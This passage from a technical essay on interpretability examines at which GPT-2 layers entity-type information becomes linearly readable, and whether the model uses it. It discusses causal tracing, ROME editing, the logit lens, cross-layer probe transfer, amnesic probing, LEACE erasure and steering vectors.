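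Geva and colleagues tested the MLPs' contribution more directly. At the last token of the name, they set the output of either the MLPs or the attention sublayers to zero for ten consecutive blocks, then measured the attributes rate at layer 40. Zeroing the early MLPs reduced the rate by about 88% on average, while zeroing attention reduced it by less than 30%.

The small effect of attention is surprising if GPT-2 has to join the pieces of a name in its first blocks. Without attention in blocks 1 to 10, the last token gets no information from the rest of the name until block 11. Perhaps GPT-2 can join the pieces in the remaining blocks, or the last token is often enough by itself. The attributes rate is also an approximate measure, especially in the early layers, where GPT-2's output step wasn't meant to be used. Geva and colleagues doubt that the approximation explains the whole trend, because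 the rate is low for the embeddings and keeps rising in the last few layers, where the approximation is better.

Attributes are also different from type. For Iron Man, the top tokens at layer 40 include "Marvel", "comics" and "armor", which suggest a fictional character. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, they include "Indonesia", "Museum", "Palace", "Bangkok" and "Jakarta", which suggest a location at least as strongly as a person. A rising attributes rate therefore doesn't prove that type becomes easier to read, though the hidden state may contain a clearer signal of Sukarno's type than these tokens show.

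If stored facts do help, type accuracy should keep improving over more layers for familiar names without a marker such as "County" than for names that have one. Type accuracy should also level off before the attributes rate does, because a few facts are enough to tell a person from a place.

Repeating the ten-block removal with a type probe instead of the attributes rate would test this directly. Removing the early MLPs should lower accuracy most for familiar names without an obvious marker. The researcher would have to train a new probe after each removal, since the old one might fail only because the vectors had changed. No published study appears to have run this test for entity types in GPT-2.

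### The dispute over causal tracing

Meng and colleagues went further and proposed that the weights of the middle MLPs store the facts. To test this, they developed ROME, a method that changes one MLP's output matrix so that the model gives a new answer, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. In GPT-2 XL, the edits generalised best to reworded prompts when they targeted the last token of the name at around the 18th layer. This was close to the layers identified by causal tracing, and they took the agreement as support for their hypothesis.

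Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, pointed out that this compares averages. If tracing shows where a particular fact is stored, editing a layer should work best for the facts that tracing finds there. They tested this on 652 facts in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual layer for edits, and close to zero at most other layers.

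The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%. A check on GPT-2 XL supported the same conclusion. Average edit success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues write that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," and suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute.

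More recent results are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares tracing with editing in two models that generate text by filling in masked words.

The paper reports a correlation of 0.98 between tracing effects and edit success across LLaDA's layers, but only 0.33 across Dream's. In both models, tracing agreed closely with two other methods for locating the important layers. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) still uses tracing to help choose which layers of Gemma-2-2B to edit.

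Which weights would be best to edit matters little for the type curve, because a probe reads hidden states. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing has helped reveal the role of early and middle MLPs at the last token of a name.

Zhang and Nanda's objection is more relevant because it concerns the tracing result itself. In GPT-2 XL, they swapped names instead of adding noise, for example replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". Restoring five neighbouring MLPs at a time gave a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but a hardly visible one with swapped names on 145 pairs of prompts. Across different numbers of restored MLPs, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

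They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings by producing vectors unlike any that occurred in training. They don't conclude that the noise results are illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks the swap gave the sharper pattern.

Entity type could be another reason for the difference. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both buildings, so the swap leaves the type unchanged, while noise destroys information about type along with everything else. Some of the recovery after noise might then come from restoring the type. This is speculation, but comparing swaps within a type to swaps between types would test it.

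A probe's best layer may differ from the layer where tracing peaks. EMBER's search selected much later layers in GPT-2 XL, which is consistent with the tracing result if type stays readable long after the blocks that made it readable.

### Whether categories have their own layers

If GPT-2 stored its knowledge of each category in a particular place, the type curve might rise at different layers for different types. Burger, Hu and Le (2024), in *Beyond Individual Facts*, looked for such places in GPT-2 medium, large and XL. They used OpenAI's chat models to generate about 120,000 facts on 34 concepts from four areas: birds, dogs, human organ systems and car systems. The bird and dog concepts follow biological classification, from a single species up to all organisms with complex cells.

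They then ran causal tracing on the facts each model completed correctly (20–23% of them for GPT-2 XL). For each concept, they ranked the layers by the effect of their MLPs at the subject's last token, then measured the correlation between rankings. A correlation of 1 means that the layers are in the same order for both sets of facts. The baseline is Meng and colleagues' collection of unrelated facts, many of them about people, places and companies.

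| Facts compared | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and dogs | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Birds and car systems | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Dogs and organ systems | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Birds and baseline | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Dogs and baseline | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.11 |

Burger and colleagues conclude that related categories have similar areas of importance. The results for GPT-2 XL fit this, but in GPT-2 medium, the areas for birds are as similar to those for car systems as to those for dogs. All four categories also resemble each other more than they resemble the baseline. Chat models wrote the facts for all four categories but not for the baseline, so some of the contrast probably comes from the style of the prompts.

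The study found no distinct layer for individual concepts. In GPT-2 XL, counting blocks from 0, the most important MLP was in block 4 for the crow genus, block 16 for the crow family and block 5 for the larger order of perching birds. Across all the concepts, it ranged from block 0 to block 16 without a clear pattern. These results don't support the idea that each entity type becomes readable at its own layer, although the study didn't train any probes and its subjects were mostly common nouns.

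The baseline, which has many names, peaked at block 17, later than any of the 34 concepts. This may be because GPT-2 needs more blocks to assemble a name and retrieve what it refers to than to process a common noun such as "lungs". But the prompts differ in too many other ways for us to be sure. A proper test would put names and common nouns into the same sentences.

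## Why accuracy levels off or falls in late layers

The early blocks make a name's type readable, but most of GPT-2's blocks come later. Whether accuracy then stays flat or falls depends on what those later blocks add to the hidden state. They can leave the type information in place or shift it to a new direction, and they can also obscure it with information about the next token.

### Why type stays readable

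For each type, a linear probe multiplies the hidden state by a weight vector *w* to get a score. A later hidden state is an earlier one plus everything the blocks in between have added. For an early layer ℓ and a later layer *r*, the score therefore changes by

$$w \cdot h^{(r)} - w \cdot h^{(\ell)} = \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{r} w \cdot \big(a^{(k)} + m^{(k)}\big)$$

where *a* and *m* are again the attention and MLP outputs. If the later blocks write nothing along *w*, the sum is zero, and a probe from layer 4 gives exactly the same answer at layer 11. To remove the type, a block would have to write the opposite of what is already there.

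A plateau doesn't even require the type to keep its direction. Suppose that the later blocks have the combined effect of multiplying every hidden state by an invertible matrix *R*, for example a rotation. Then

$$W h^{(\ell)} = \big(W R^{-1}\big)\, h^{(r)}$$

so a probe with the weights $WR^{-1}$ makes the same predictions at layer *r* as the old probe made at layer ℓ. A layer sweep trains a new probe at every layer, and the new probe can find these weights. The accuracy curve would be flat in both cases, although the type never moved in the first and moved a good deal in the second.

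*interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post about GPT-2's intermediate layers, gives two reasons to expect little rotation in GPT-2. First, a network in which each block adds to its input tends to keep the same coordinates unless changing them improves its predictions. Second, training usually penalises the squares of the weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. If a weight of 12 in one block could have the same effect as a weight of 1 in each of twelve blocks, the penalty would be 144 for the first and only 12 for the second.

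### From the current token to the next

GPT-2 uses the hidden state at "Baghdad" to predict the next token, and later tokens can also attend to it. After the last block there is no more attention, so the final hidden state is used only for prediction. We might therefore expect the late layers to drop information that doesn't help predict the next token.

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) tested this by training small six-layer models with the same architecture and data on three objectives: predicting the next word, filling in masked words as BERT does, and translating. They collected hidden states for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, grouped each layer's states into 10,000 clusters, and estimated the mutual information between a state's cluster and the token. In the next-word model, the states in deeper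 layers carried less information about the current token and more about the next one.

The estimates are made by sorting hidden states into clusters, which discards small differences between them. They therefore show which information most affects the distances between hidden states, and this can change even if no information is lost in Shannon's sense. This makes the estimates compatible with Nikolaou and colleagues' proof that a hidden state identifies the whole text before it.

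A second experiment examined a property closer to entity type, the supertag, which is a grammatical label that records what a word combines with on its left and right. For 1,000 occurrences of each of 100 words, Voita and colleagues checked how often the nearest hidden states had the same supertag. In the next-word model, agreement on the left-hand part of the tag rose with depth and then fell. The hidden states had gained information about how the word relates to the preceding words, and this information later became less prominent. An entity type that GPT-2 infers from context could follow the same pattern.

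I expect the effect on a type probe to be weaker, for two reasons. First, nearest neighbours depend on all the coordinates, whereas a linear probe can ignore those unrelated to its label. Second, type helps predict the next token. "Said" is more likely after a person's name than after a city's, and "shares" is more likely after a company's. GPT-2 is therefore probably less likely to discard type than the exact spelling of a surname, which fits Li and Subramani's finding that word identity declines with depth.

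In the masked-word model, by contrast, information about the current token fell at first but came back in the top two layers, where the model has to reconstruct that token. A late decline in BERT therefore can't have quite the same cause as one in GPT-2.

### The logit lens

*interpreting GPT* introduced a way to watch the next-token prediction form inside GPT-2 itself. The logit lens applies the model's output step to an intermediate hidden state, as if the remaining blocks did not exist:

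$$\hat{p}^{(\ell)}_{\text{next}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(E \,\mathrm{norm}(h^{(\ell)})\big)$$

*E* is GPT-2's embedding matrix, which has one row for each of the 50,257 tokens and also serves as the output matrix. The norm function is layer normalisation without its learned parts. Unlike a probe, the lens needs no training or labels.

The post applies the lens to GPT-2 XL as it reads part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. In some very early layers the top guesses are nonsense. After that they are often words of the right kind, and by the middle of the network the final answer usually ranks near the top. After "model with 175", for example, the guess is "million" for a while before it changes to a comma. (The correct word is "billion".)

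The turn towards prediction begins early. After a single block, the decoded distribution already resembles the final output more than it resembles the input token. The post reports this as a surprise, because the expected pattern was for early layers to look like the input, late layers to look like the output, and the change to come somewhere in the middle.

An addendum to the post qualifies this. The input token often still ranks in the hundreds or low thousands out of 50,257, and a rare word such as "plasma" can stay much more visible. When the text repeats a phrase that ended in "plasma", GPT-2 XL predicts the word again, but the word reaches the top of the ranking only in the very last layers. The model must have kept it somewhere the lens couldn't show. According to the post, the lens shows only some of what a hidden state contains, so a word or type that the lens doesn't show may still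 be in the hidden state.

If GPT-2 XL starts shifting towards next-token prediction after block 1, and EMBER's probe still works best at layers 30 and 36, then entity types remain readable alongside that prediction for most of the network. The shift is therefore not enough by itself to lower the probe's accuracy.

The output matrix also suits the last layer better than the others, which may explain some of the nonsense it produces from early layers. Researchers have since developed many variants of the logit lens, and *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) includes a family tree of them.

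### How prediction could lower a probe's accuracy

Later blocks can make type harder to read without erasing any of it. Suppose that, along the probe's best direction, persons average +1 and locations average −1, and the names of each type vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.6. If the variation has a normal distribution, a threshold at zero classifies about 95% of names correctly. Now let the later blocks add information about the next token that varies independently along the same direction, also with a standard deviation of 0.6. The total is

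$$\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.6^2} \approx 0.85$$

and accuracy falls to about 88%, although the two averages are as far apart as before.

A new probe can often avoid part of this loss. If the added information also appears in other coordinates, the probe can use those to subtract it, or it can choose a direction with less interference. Having 768 coordinates usually makes some correction possible, but the probe needs enough training names to learn it, so a decline in the late layers may shrink as the training set grows. Repeating the sweep with several training sizes would show how much of the decline comes from too little data.

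### Why intermediate layers can give better features

The best-known recent evidence that middle layers can outperform the last one comes from Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*. They tested representations from every layer of several models, including Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba (which is not a transformer), on 32 tasks such as classifying, clustering and ranking texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often around the middle.

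To explain this, they measured how spread out the hidden states of a text are. Put the states of its *N* tokens into the rows of a matrix *Z*, and let λ₁, …, λ_N be the eigenvalues of *ZZ*ᵀ. Each eigenvalue, as a share of their sum, is the fraction of the total squared length that lies along one direction. The entropy of these shares is

$$S_1(Z) = -\sum_i q_i \log q_i, \qquad q_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

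If four directions each hold an equal share of the variance, the entropy is 1.39. If one direction holds 97% and the other three hold 1% each, the entropy is 0.17 and the states are highly compressed.

In Pythia, which predicts the next token as GPT-2 does, entropy dips strongly in the middle layers, while BERT shows a much smaller dip. Skean and colleagues found the same contrast in image models. Four models that don't predict images piece by piece became steadily more accurate towards the last layer, while AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image, had both an entropy dip and its best accuracy in the middle layers. The researchers conclude that next-token training drives this compression, and that the middle layers balance keeping useful information against discarding noise.

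In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, performance also closely tracked how sharply the path of hidden states turns from token to token and how little a text's representation changes after small edits such as swapped characters.

I find the result about tasks more convincing than the explanation. BERT's intermediate layers also beat its last layer, even though BERT has hardly any dip in entropy, so compression can't be necessary for the effect. The dip may also come from the very long hidden state that many models have at the first token. In a 40-token text where one state is 30 times as long as each of the others, that state accounts for 900/939, or 96%, of the total squared length. Entropy will then be low whatever the other 39 tokens contain, unless the researcher rescales the states first.

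The tasks also involve whole texts, while a type probe classifies a single name. Skean and colleagues tested neither GPT-2 nor entity types, so their results only make a late decline in GPT-2 plausible.

A low score at the last layer may also depend on which part of the block the vector comes from. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) compares the outputs of the components inside each block, such as attention and normalisation. Choosing the best combination of layer and component improved on the final residual stream much more than choosing the best layer alone.

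### Intrinsic dimension

Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, asked why intermediate layers predict human brain activity better than the last layer does. Part of their answer concerns intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways a set of points varies locally. A crumpled sheet of paper occupies three-dimensional space but has an intrinsic dimension of 2. On a surface of dimension *d*, doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbours by about 2^*d*, so researchers can estimate the dimension from the distances between neighbouring points.

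They estimated it at each layer of six next-token models from the last-token states of 10,000 random 20-word texts. The smallest model, with 125 million parameters, is about the size of GPT-2 small. Three measurements changed with depth in different ways:

| Measurement | Change with depth |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | tends to peak in the middle layers |
| Accuracy of linear probes for meaning | highest near the peak in dimension |
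| Error in predicting the next token | falls throughout, lowest at the last layer |

The layers that best predicted brain activity were 40–70% of the way through the model. Cheng and colleagues propose that the model first builds up a rich description of the text, then narrows it down to a prediction. In Pythia-6.9B, the peak in dimension emerged during training and settled at layer 13 of 32, so it isn't just a consequence of the architecture.

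High dimension alone doesn't make a layer informative, however. In the same study, random features of the same text with a high intrinsic dimension reached a correlation with brain activity of only about 0.04, compared with more than 0.1 for the best model layers. High dimension is therefore a sign that a layer contains many learned features, but we can't tell from it whether entity type is one of them.

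In the middle of Pythia, intrinsic dimension peaks and entropy dips. The two are compatible because entropy gives most weight to the directions with the most variance among the tokens of one text, while intrinsic dimension counts the ways, large or small, in which states from many texts differ locally. A few directions with very high variance and many with low variance can therefore produce low entropy and high intrinsic dimension together. Standardising the vectors lets a type probe use the low-variance directions as well, so the dip in entropy doesn't reliably indicate what the probe can read.

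### Testing a probe at another layer

An ordinary sweep can't distinguish type information that stays put from type information that moves, because it fits a new probe each time. To tell them apart, the researcher trains a probe at one layer and applies it unchanged at another. Doing this for every pair of layers in GPT-2 small gives a 13 × 13 table of accuracies, with the ordinary sweep on its diagonal. Some invented results for layers 6 and 11 show how to interpret it:

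| New probe at layer 11 | Layer 6 probe at layer 11 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 91% | type has kept its direction |
| 92% | 45% | type is still readable, but in a different form |
| 75% | 74% | same direction, with more interference |
| 75% | 40% | different form and harder to read |

The old probe can also fail for trivial reasons. Hidden states grow longer with depth, so *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) keeps only their direction when it uses one probe on several layers. A shift in the average hidden state can also push every name across the probe's threshold. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) attributes one drop in its transfer scores to the threshold rather than the representation. Subtracting each layer's mean hidden state and dividing by the typical length of that layer's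 hidden states removes most of this problem.

That paper trained 243 probes on a transformer that solves puzzles with digits. Probes from layers 1 to 3 failed at every later layer, while those from layers 4 to 7 worked almost perfectly throughout the middle of the network. Gilg and colleagues found a similar division when they probed for a model's preferences. Probes from layer 26 onwards predicted well at any other layer in that range, but probes transferred poorly between the early and late halves of the model. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) describes the same sequence for concepts in general, whose directions rotate while the model assembles them and then become much more stable.

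If entity type in GPT-2 behaves like this, probes trained on earlier layers should fail on later ones while accuracy is still rising, and start to transfer near the beginning of the plateau. The table would then be a better guide to where the plateau starts than the layer with the highest accuracy. Nobody appears to have published such a table for entity types in GPT-2.

*Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026) also gives evidence of changes late in the network. It studies Greek sentences with varying word order. Probes trained separately at each layer could already distinguish the sentence types in the early layers. Their accuracy peaked in the middle layers and fell towards chance in the final ones. To compare how the layers encode this information, the paper also tests a single probe, trained on layers 20 to 31 together, on layers 0 to 19.

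A rotation alone can't explain the fall towards chance, because a newly trained probe would have adjusted to it. Something else must have made the sentence type harder for a linear probe to read at that token, whether interference, nonlinear encoding or removal of the information.

A companion test looks at the blocks' contributions directly. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) trains its probes on the difference between two consecutive hidden states,

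$$\Delta_\ell = h^{(\ell+1)} - h^{(\ell)}$$

which leaves out most of what the stream already contained. Applied to entity type, this could show whether late blocks still write anything related to it. A high score would be ambiguous, though. A block that cancels the type has to write a different correction for persons than for locations, so a probe could read the type from the correction. Multiplying Δ by the earlier layer's probe weights would show whether the block strengthens the type or weakens it.

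### Layers that differ but share directions

A linear classifier can tell which layer of GPT-2 a hidden state came from. Its accuracy reached 92% for GPT-2 small, compared with 8% for guessing among the 13 layers, and was about 60% for GPT-2 XL, compared with 2% for guessing. Differences in the length of the hidden states explain only part of this accuracy, since rescaling every state to the same length in GPT-2 medium lowered it from 83% to 64%.

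It is tempting to conclude that each layer uses its own part of the space, and that type must therefore move from layer to layer. But the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose that each hidden state has the form

$$h^{(\ell)} = c^{(\ell)} + v_{\text{type}} + \text{other information}$$

where *c* differs between layers but is the same for every name, and *v* differs between types but is the same at every layer. One classifier can identify the layer from *c* while another identifies the type from *v*, and the second will work at all layers if *c* doesn't affect its scores. Telling the layers apart is a different task from reading type across them.

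Work from Anthropic's fellowship programme suggests that models do reuse directions in this way. An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons,

$$m^{(\ell)} = \sum_n g_n^{(\ell)}\, v_n^{(\ell)}$$

apart from a constant. The activation *g* depends on the text, while *v* is a fixed vector for each neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, tested whether the meaning of such a vector depends on depth by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. They found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

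This is stronger evidence for persistence than a flat sweep can provide, because it concerns the effect of the same vector at different depths. It runs against earlier studies, cited by Shone and Dunlap, that found representations changing from layer to layer, but both findings can be true. Each neuron's vector may keep its meaning while the mix of active neurons changes, and the best direction for a probe depends on the whole mix.

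Shone and Dunlap used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is much newer and larger than GPT-2, and an individual neuron's vector differs from a direction for "person" or "organisation". Their experiment would be easy to repeat on GPT-2, and moving the type direction along with the neurons' vectors would connect the experiment to the type curve.

### Matching the explanations to GPT-2's curves

Persistence is the simplest explanation for a flat curve. It fits Li, Cotterell and Sachan's result for GPT-2 small, where a probe on the last layer scored close to one on a mixture of all the layers. The result would fit equally well if later layers re-encoded the entity type in a form that a linear probe could still read, and only a transfer test could rule that out.

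The shift towards next-token prediction in late layers is a better candidate for explaining a fall in accuracy, probably because it interferes with reading the entity type. This explanation fits the slight decline for grammaticality in GPT-2 XL. If it also applies to entity type, accuracy should fall least for distinctions that help predict the next word. A layer sweep could test this by comparing pairs of types that tend to be followed by different words with pairs that aren't. If accuracy drops suddenly at the last layer alone, the cause may instead be the final normalisation.

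Neither account explains where the plateau begins, which depends on how quickly the early blocks assemble the name and its context. They also don't explain why EMBER's selected layer shifts between datasets, though these shifts are probably due to chance. Next-token prediction also can't explain late declines in models that weren't trained on it. Conditional probing removed most of the decline in RoBERTa's part-of-speech curve. Running it on GPT-2 would show whether a late fall in type accuracy comes from losing clues in the name itself or information drawn from context.

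## Whether GPT-2 uses the type information a probe finds

High probe accuracy at layer 6 shows that the type can be read from the hidden states there, but not whether GPT-2's predictions would change if the type were missing.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed how wide this gap can be. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For some networks, they kept only training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense was then the same in every example, so it could not help with the task. They later probed the networks for the tense of new sentences, where guessing gives 50%. For a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence, the accuracies were:

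| Word vectors at the start of training | Ordinary pairs, same number | Past-tense pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Random | 63.8% | 63.1% |

Probes detected tense about as well whether or not the task could make use of it. Much of the tense information came from the GloVe vectors, but even networks that started from random vectors encoded some of it. In an artificial version of the task, the answer depended only on the first letters of two strings. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, and a probe could still detect it far more often than chance.

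Entity type helps predict the next token, so it would be surprising if GPT-2 made no use of it. But GPT-2 may not use all the type information a probe can read, and it may not use that information at the layer where the probe reads it best.

### Readable grammar and grammatical behaviour

If models use the grammatical information that probes find, models from which probes recover grammar more accurately should also behave more grammatically. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 models, including all four sizes of GPT-2. They trained linear probes to recover the grammatical tree of a sentence and used the result from each model's best layer. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to the correct sentence in the minimal pairs of BLiMP, which He and colleagues also used.

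The main probe's score explained about 5% of the variation in behaviour between models, and the relationship was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12). Among 13 grammatical phenomena, only agreement between pronouns and their antecedents gave a significant result. Even that result is doubtful, because a control probe for word meaning could also predict performance on one of the grammatical tests.

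For some difficult tests, Agarwal and colleagues also checked, sentence by sentence, whether the probe found the relevant link, such as the one between subject and verb, and whether the model preferred the correct sentence. The two outcomes matched only 40–60% of the time.

This is good evidence against using probe accuracy to rank models by ability, but weaker evidence about what happens inside any one model. Overall BLiMP scores ranged only from about 78% to 86%, which leaves little variation to explain, and a model could depend heavily on its grammatical representations without having the most readable ones. To find out whether a model uses type information, researchers have to change the type in a hidden state, leave as much else as possible alone, and see whether the output changes. Causal tracing also intervenes on the model, but its noise destroys all the information about a name at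 once.

### Erasing the type

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove a property from the hidden states and measure the damage to the model's predictions. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden states at one layer.
2. Subtract the part of each hidden state that the classifier responds to.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until it does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.
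4. Run the rest of the model on the altered states.

With *W* for the classifier's weights and $W^{+}$ for their pseudoinverse, the second step is

$$h' = h - W^{+}Wh$$

so that $Wh' = 0$ and the classifier gives every name the same scores.

Any large change to the hidden states could harm the model, so a control run removes the same number of random directions. A second control gives the correct labels back to the model and retrains its output step. If accuracy recovers, the missing labels can explain the drop in accuracy.

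Elazar and colleagues tested six properties in BERT-base, including OntoNotes entity labels. They measured how well BERT predicted each word, both with the word visible in the input and with a mask in its place:

| Change to the last layer | Word visible | Word masked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 57.7% |
| Random directions removed | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| Entity labels removed | 83.1% | 48.4% |
| Entity labels removed, then supplied | 96.1% | 60.4% |

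BERT therefore seems to use something that the entity labels capture, but it may not be type. The labels covered every token, including the roughly 86% that were not part of a name, so the procedure also erased the difference between names and ordinary words. To test type alone, one would fit the classifiers only to names.

By contrast, removing information about phrase boundaries from the representations of visible words slightly improved BERT's predictions, even though a probe could identify the boundaries with 83–85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal harmed BERT's predictions.

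Elazar and colleagues also erased the labels from one layer at a time. For entity labels, this did the most damage at layer 4 when the words were masked and at layer 11 when they were visible. The damage at layer 11 reached 31 points. Neither setting matches GPT-2, which always has access to the name and predicts the token after it.

A small effect at an early layer is also hard to interpret. The procedure removes only what a linear classifier can find, so later blocks may rebuild the property from what is left. When the input words were not masked, BERT's later layers largely recovered part-of-speech information removed at any of the first seven layers, but recovered much less when it was removed at a higher layer.

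### Erasing less with LEACE

Repeated removal can destroy most of the hidden state. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiment and compared it with two gentler methods. For 45 fine-grained parts of speech, starting from an accuracy of 94.1%, the results were:

| Method | Random directions in the control | Accuracy without the property | Accuracy in the control |
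|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated removal | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

Removing 765 of BERT-base's 768 dimensions leaves little information of any kind. Removing random directions did more harm than removing the property, so the original method failed its own control. It also failed for grammatical dependencies. Both newer methods passed for all three properties that Dobrzeniecka and colleagues tested. The team left out entity labels, partly because it lacked the data and partly because it considered the earlier results unclear.

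Mean projection removes one direction per type, the difference between the average hidden state for that type and the average for all the others. LEACE does something similar but takes account of correlations between coordinates. It rests on a theorem in *LEACE* (2023): no linear probe can achieve a lower cross-entropy loss than constant guessing if and only if every type has the same average hidden state. LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change in mean squared distance:

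$$h' = h - A^{+}PA\,\big(h - \mathbb{E}[h]\big), \qquad A = \big(\Sigma_{hh}^{1/2}\big)^{+}$$

Here $\Sigma_{hh}$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Multiplying by *A* whitens them, so that all directions in which they vary have the same variance. *P* then projects them onto the directions that correlate with type, $A^{+}$ returns this projection to the original scale, and the formula subtracts it from the hidden state. For four entity types, LEACE removes at most three of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions.

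Hidden states can still contain type information when the types have equal averages. In the earlier example of two cities and two companies at the corners of a square, both types already average (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank two groups differently when their averages are equal. Suppose nine of ten person names score 1 and the tenth scores −9, while nine of ten location names score −1 and the tenth scores 9. Both types average 0, so a probe trained with cross-entropy would learn nothing from this score. But a threshold at zero would classify 90% of the names correctly.

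Erasure can also make an unused property look important. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, trained a small transformer to compute the remainder when *a*² + *b* is divided by 113. The task never requires *b*², but erasing it with LEACE still lowered accuracy, because anything that identifies *b* also reveals *b*², so erasing *b*² damages the information about *b*. Erasing type could similarly damage information about the name in GPT-2's early layers, where a name's tokens are easy to read and often reveal its type. The risk should be smaller with four types than with the 57 possible values of *b*².

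*LEACE* proposes concept scrubbing, which erases a property at every layer in turn to stop later blocks from rebuilding it. For GPT-2, a researcher could scrub entity type only from layer ℓ upwards and repeat this for each ℓ. The results would show how much the model still depends on type from each layer onwards.

### Adding a type direction

Instead of removing the type, a researcher can try to change it by steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden state. A natural choice is the difference between the average states of two types:

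$$v = \mu_{\text{organisation}} - \mu_{\text{person}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

With α = 1, this moves the average hidden state for people exactly to the average for organisations. If GPT-2 uses the direction, it should then give more probability to words that would follow an organisation's name when it predicts what comes after "Ekeus".

The probe's own weights are a poorer choice of direction to add to the hidden state, because the best direction for reading a property can differ from the direction that encodes it. Suppose a hidden state is (*t* + *n*, *n*), where *t* is the type and *n* is unrelated. A probe can recover *t* by subtracting the second number from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). Adding those weights to the state would also change the second number, which doesn't depend on type.

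Lepori and colleagues found an extreme case of this problem in another toy model. They adjusted hidden states until a probe predicted a different value for a variable that the model does use. This worked every time with linear probes, but the model's output changed to match only 1% of the time. So a model may still use a property even when an intervention based on a probe fails.

The usual control, adding a random vector of the same length as *v*, is necessary but weak. Hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random vector mostly points in directions where they vary little, so almost any systematic difference between names could have a larger effect than a random vector. A stricter control would add the difference between frequent and rare names, rescaled to the length of *v*.

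Too large an α can also push the hidden state far outside its normal range. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* reports that steering often degrades a model's general performance, and recommends checking for this on ordinary text. If GPT-2 becomes worse at predicting text in general, a lower probability for "who" after a person's name is only weak evidence that it uses the type information.

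Even when steering works cleanly, it doesn't show that the model normally represents the property this way. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla compared steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B-IT with features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break hidden states down into many components. The features for a concept appeared among the 20 strongest components of its steering vector at most 0.4% of the time. This result depends on the autoencoder having found the right features, but it is a reason to treat steering mainly as evidence of how the model can be made to behave, and only secondarily as evidence of how it represents the property.

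### Hewitt's argument against relying on linearity

The linear representation hypothesis is that high-level concepts correspond to directions in a model's hidden states. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) tests two assumptions that often accompany the hypothesis: that a longer vector means more of the same feature, and that adding two vectors combines their features.

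In the first experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single vector *v* and four strengths α. Each strength made the model perform a different task, such as writing with negative sentiment, and none of the other three. In the second, Hewitt found two vectors that each produced their own behaviour, but whose sum produced a third, unrelated one.

One objection is that these vectors are artificial, since Hewitt optimised them to behave strangely, whereas a difference between averages comes from the model's ordinary states. Hewitt replies that averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd too, and that optimised vectors generally steer better. Anyone who considers some vectors more natural should define "natural", though Hewitt accepts that a suitable definition may exist.

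Hewitt also acknowledges evidence for linearity, including that linear probes and additive steering work well, that networks contain a surprising amount of linear structure, and that better networks tend to build simple representations of complex concepts. The experiments don't rule out that some directions are linear.

The objection about natural vectors partly applies to entity type. Hewitt's experiments prove that a model can respond to a direction in a very nonlinear way, but they don't show that it responds this way to the directions a type probe finds. They do show that linearity has to be tested in each case, which for GPT-2 means trying several values of α. If α = 0.5 makes "Ekeus" behave a little like an organisation and α = 1 makes it behave fully like one, a linear description is adequate over that range, though it may still fail at α = 3.

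### Swapping states between two prompts

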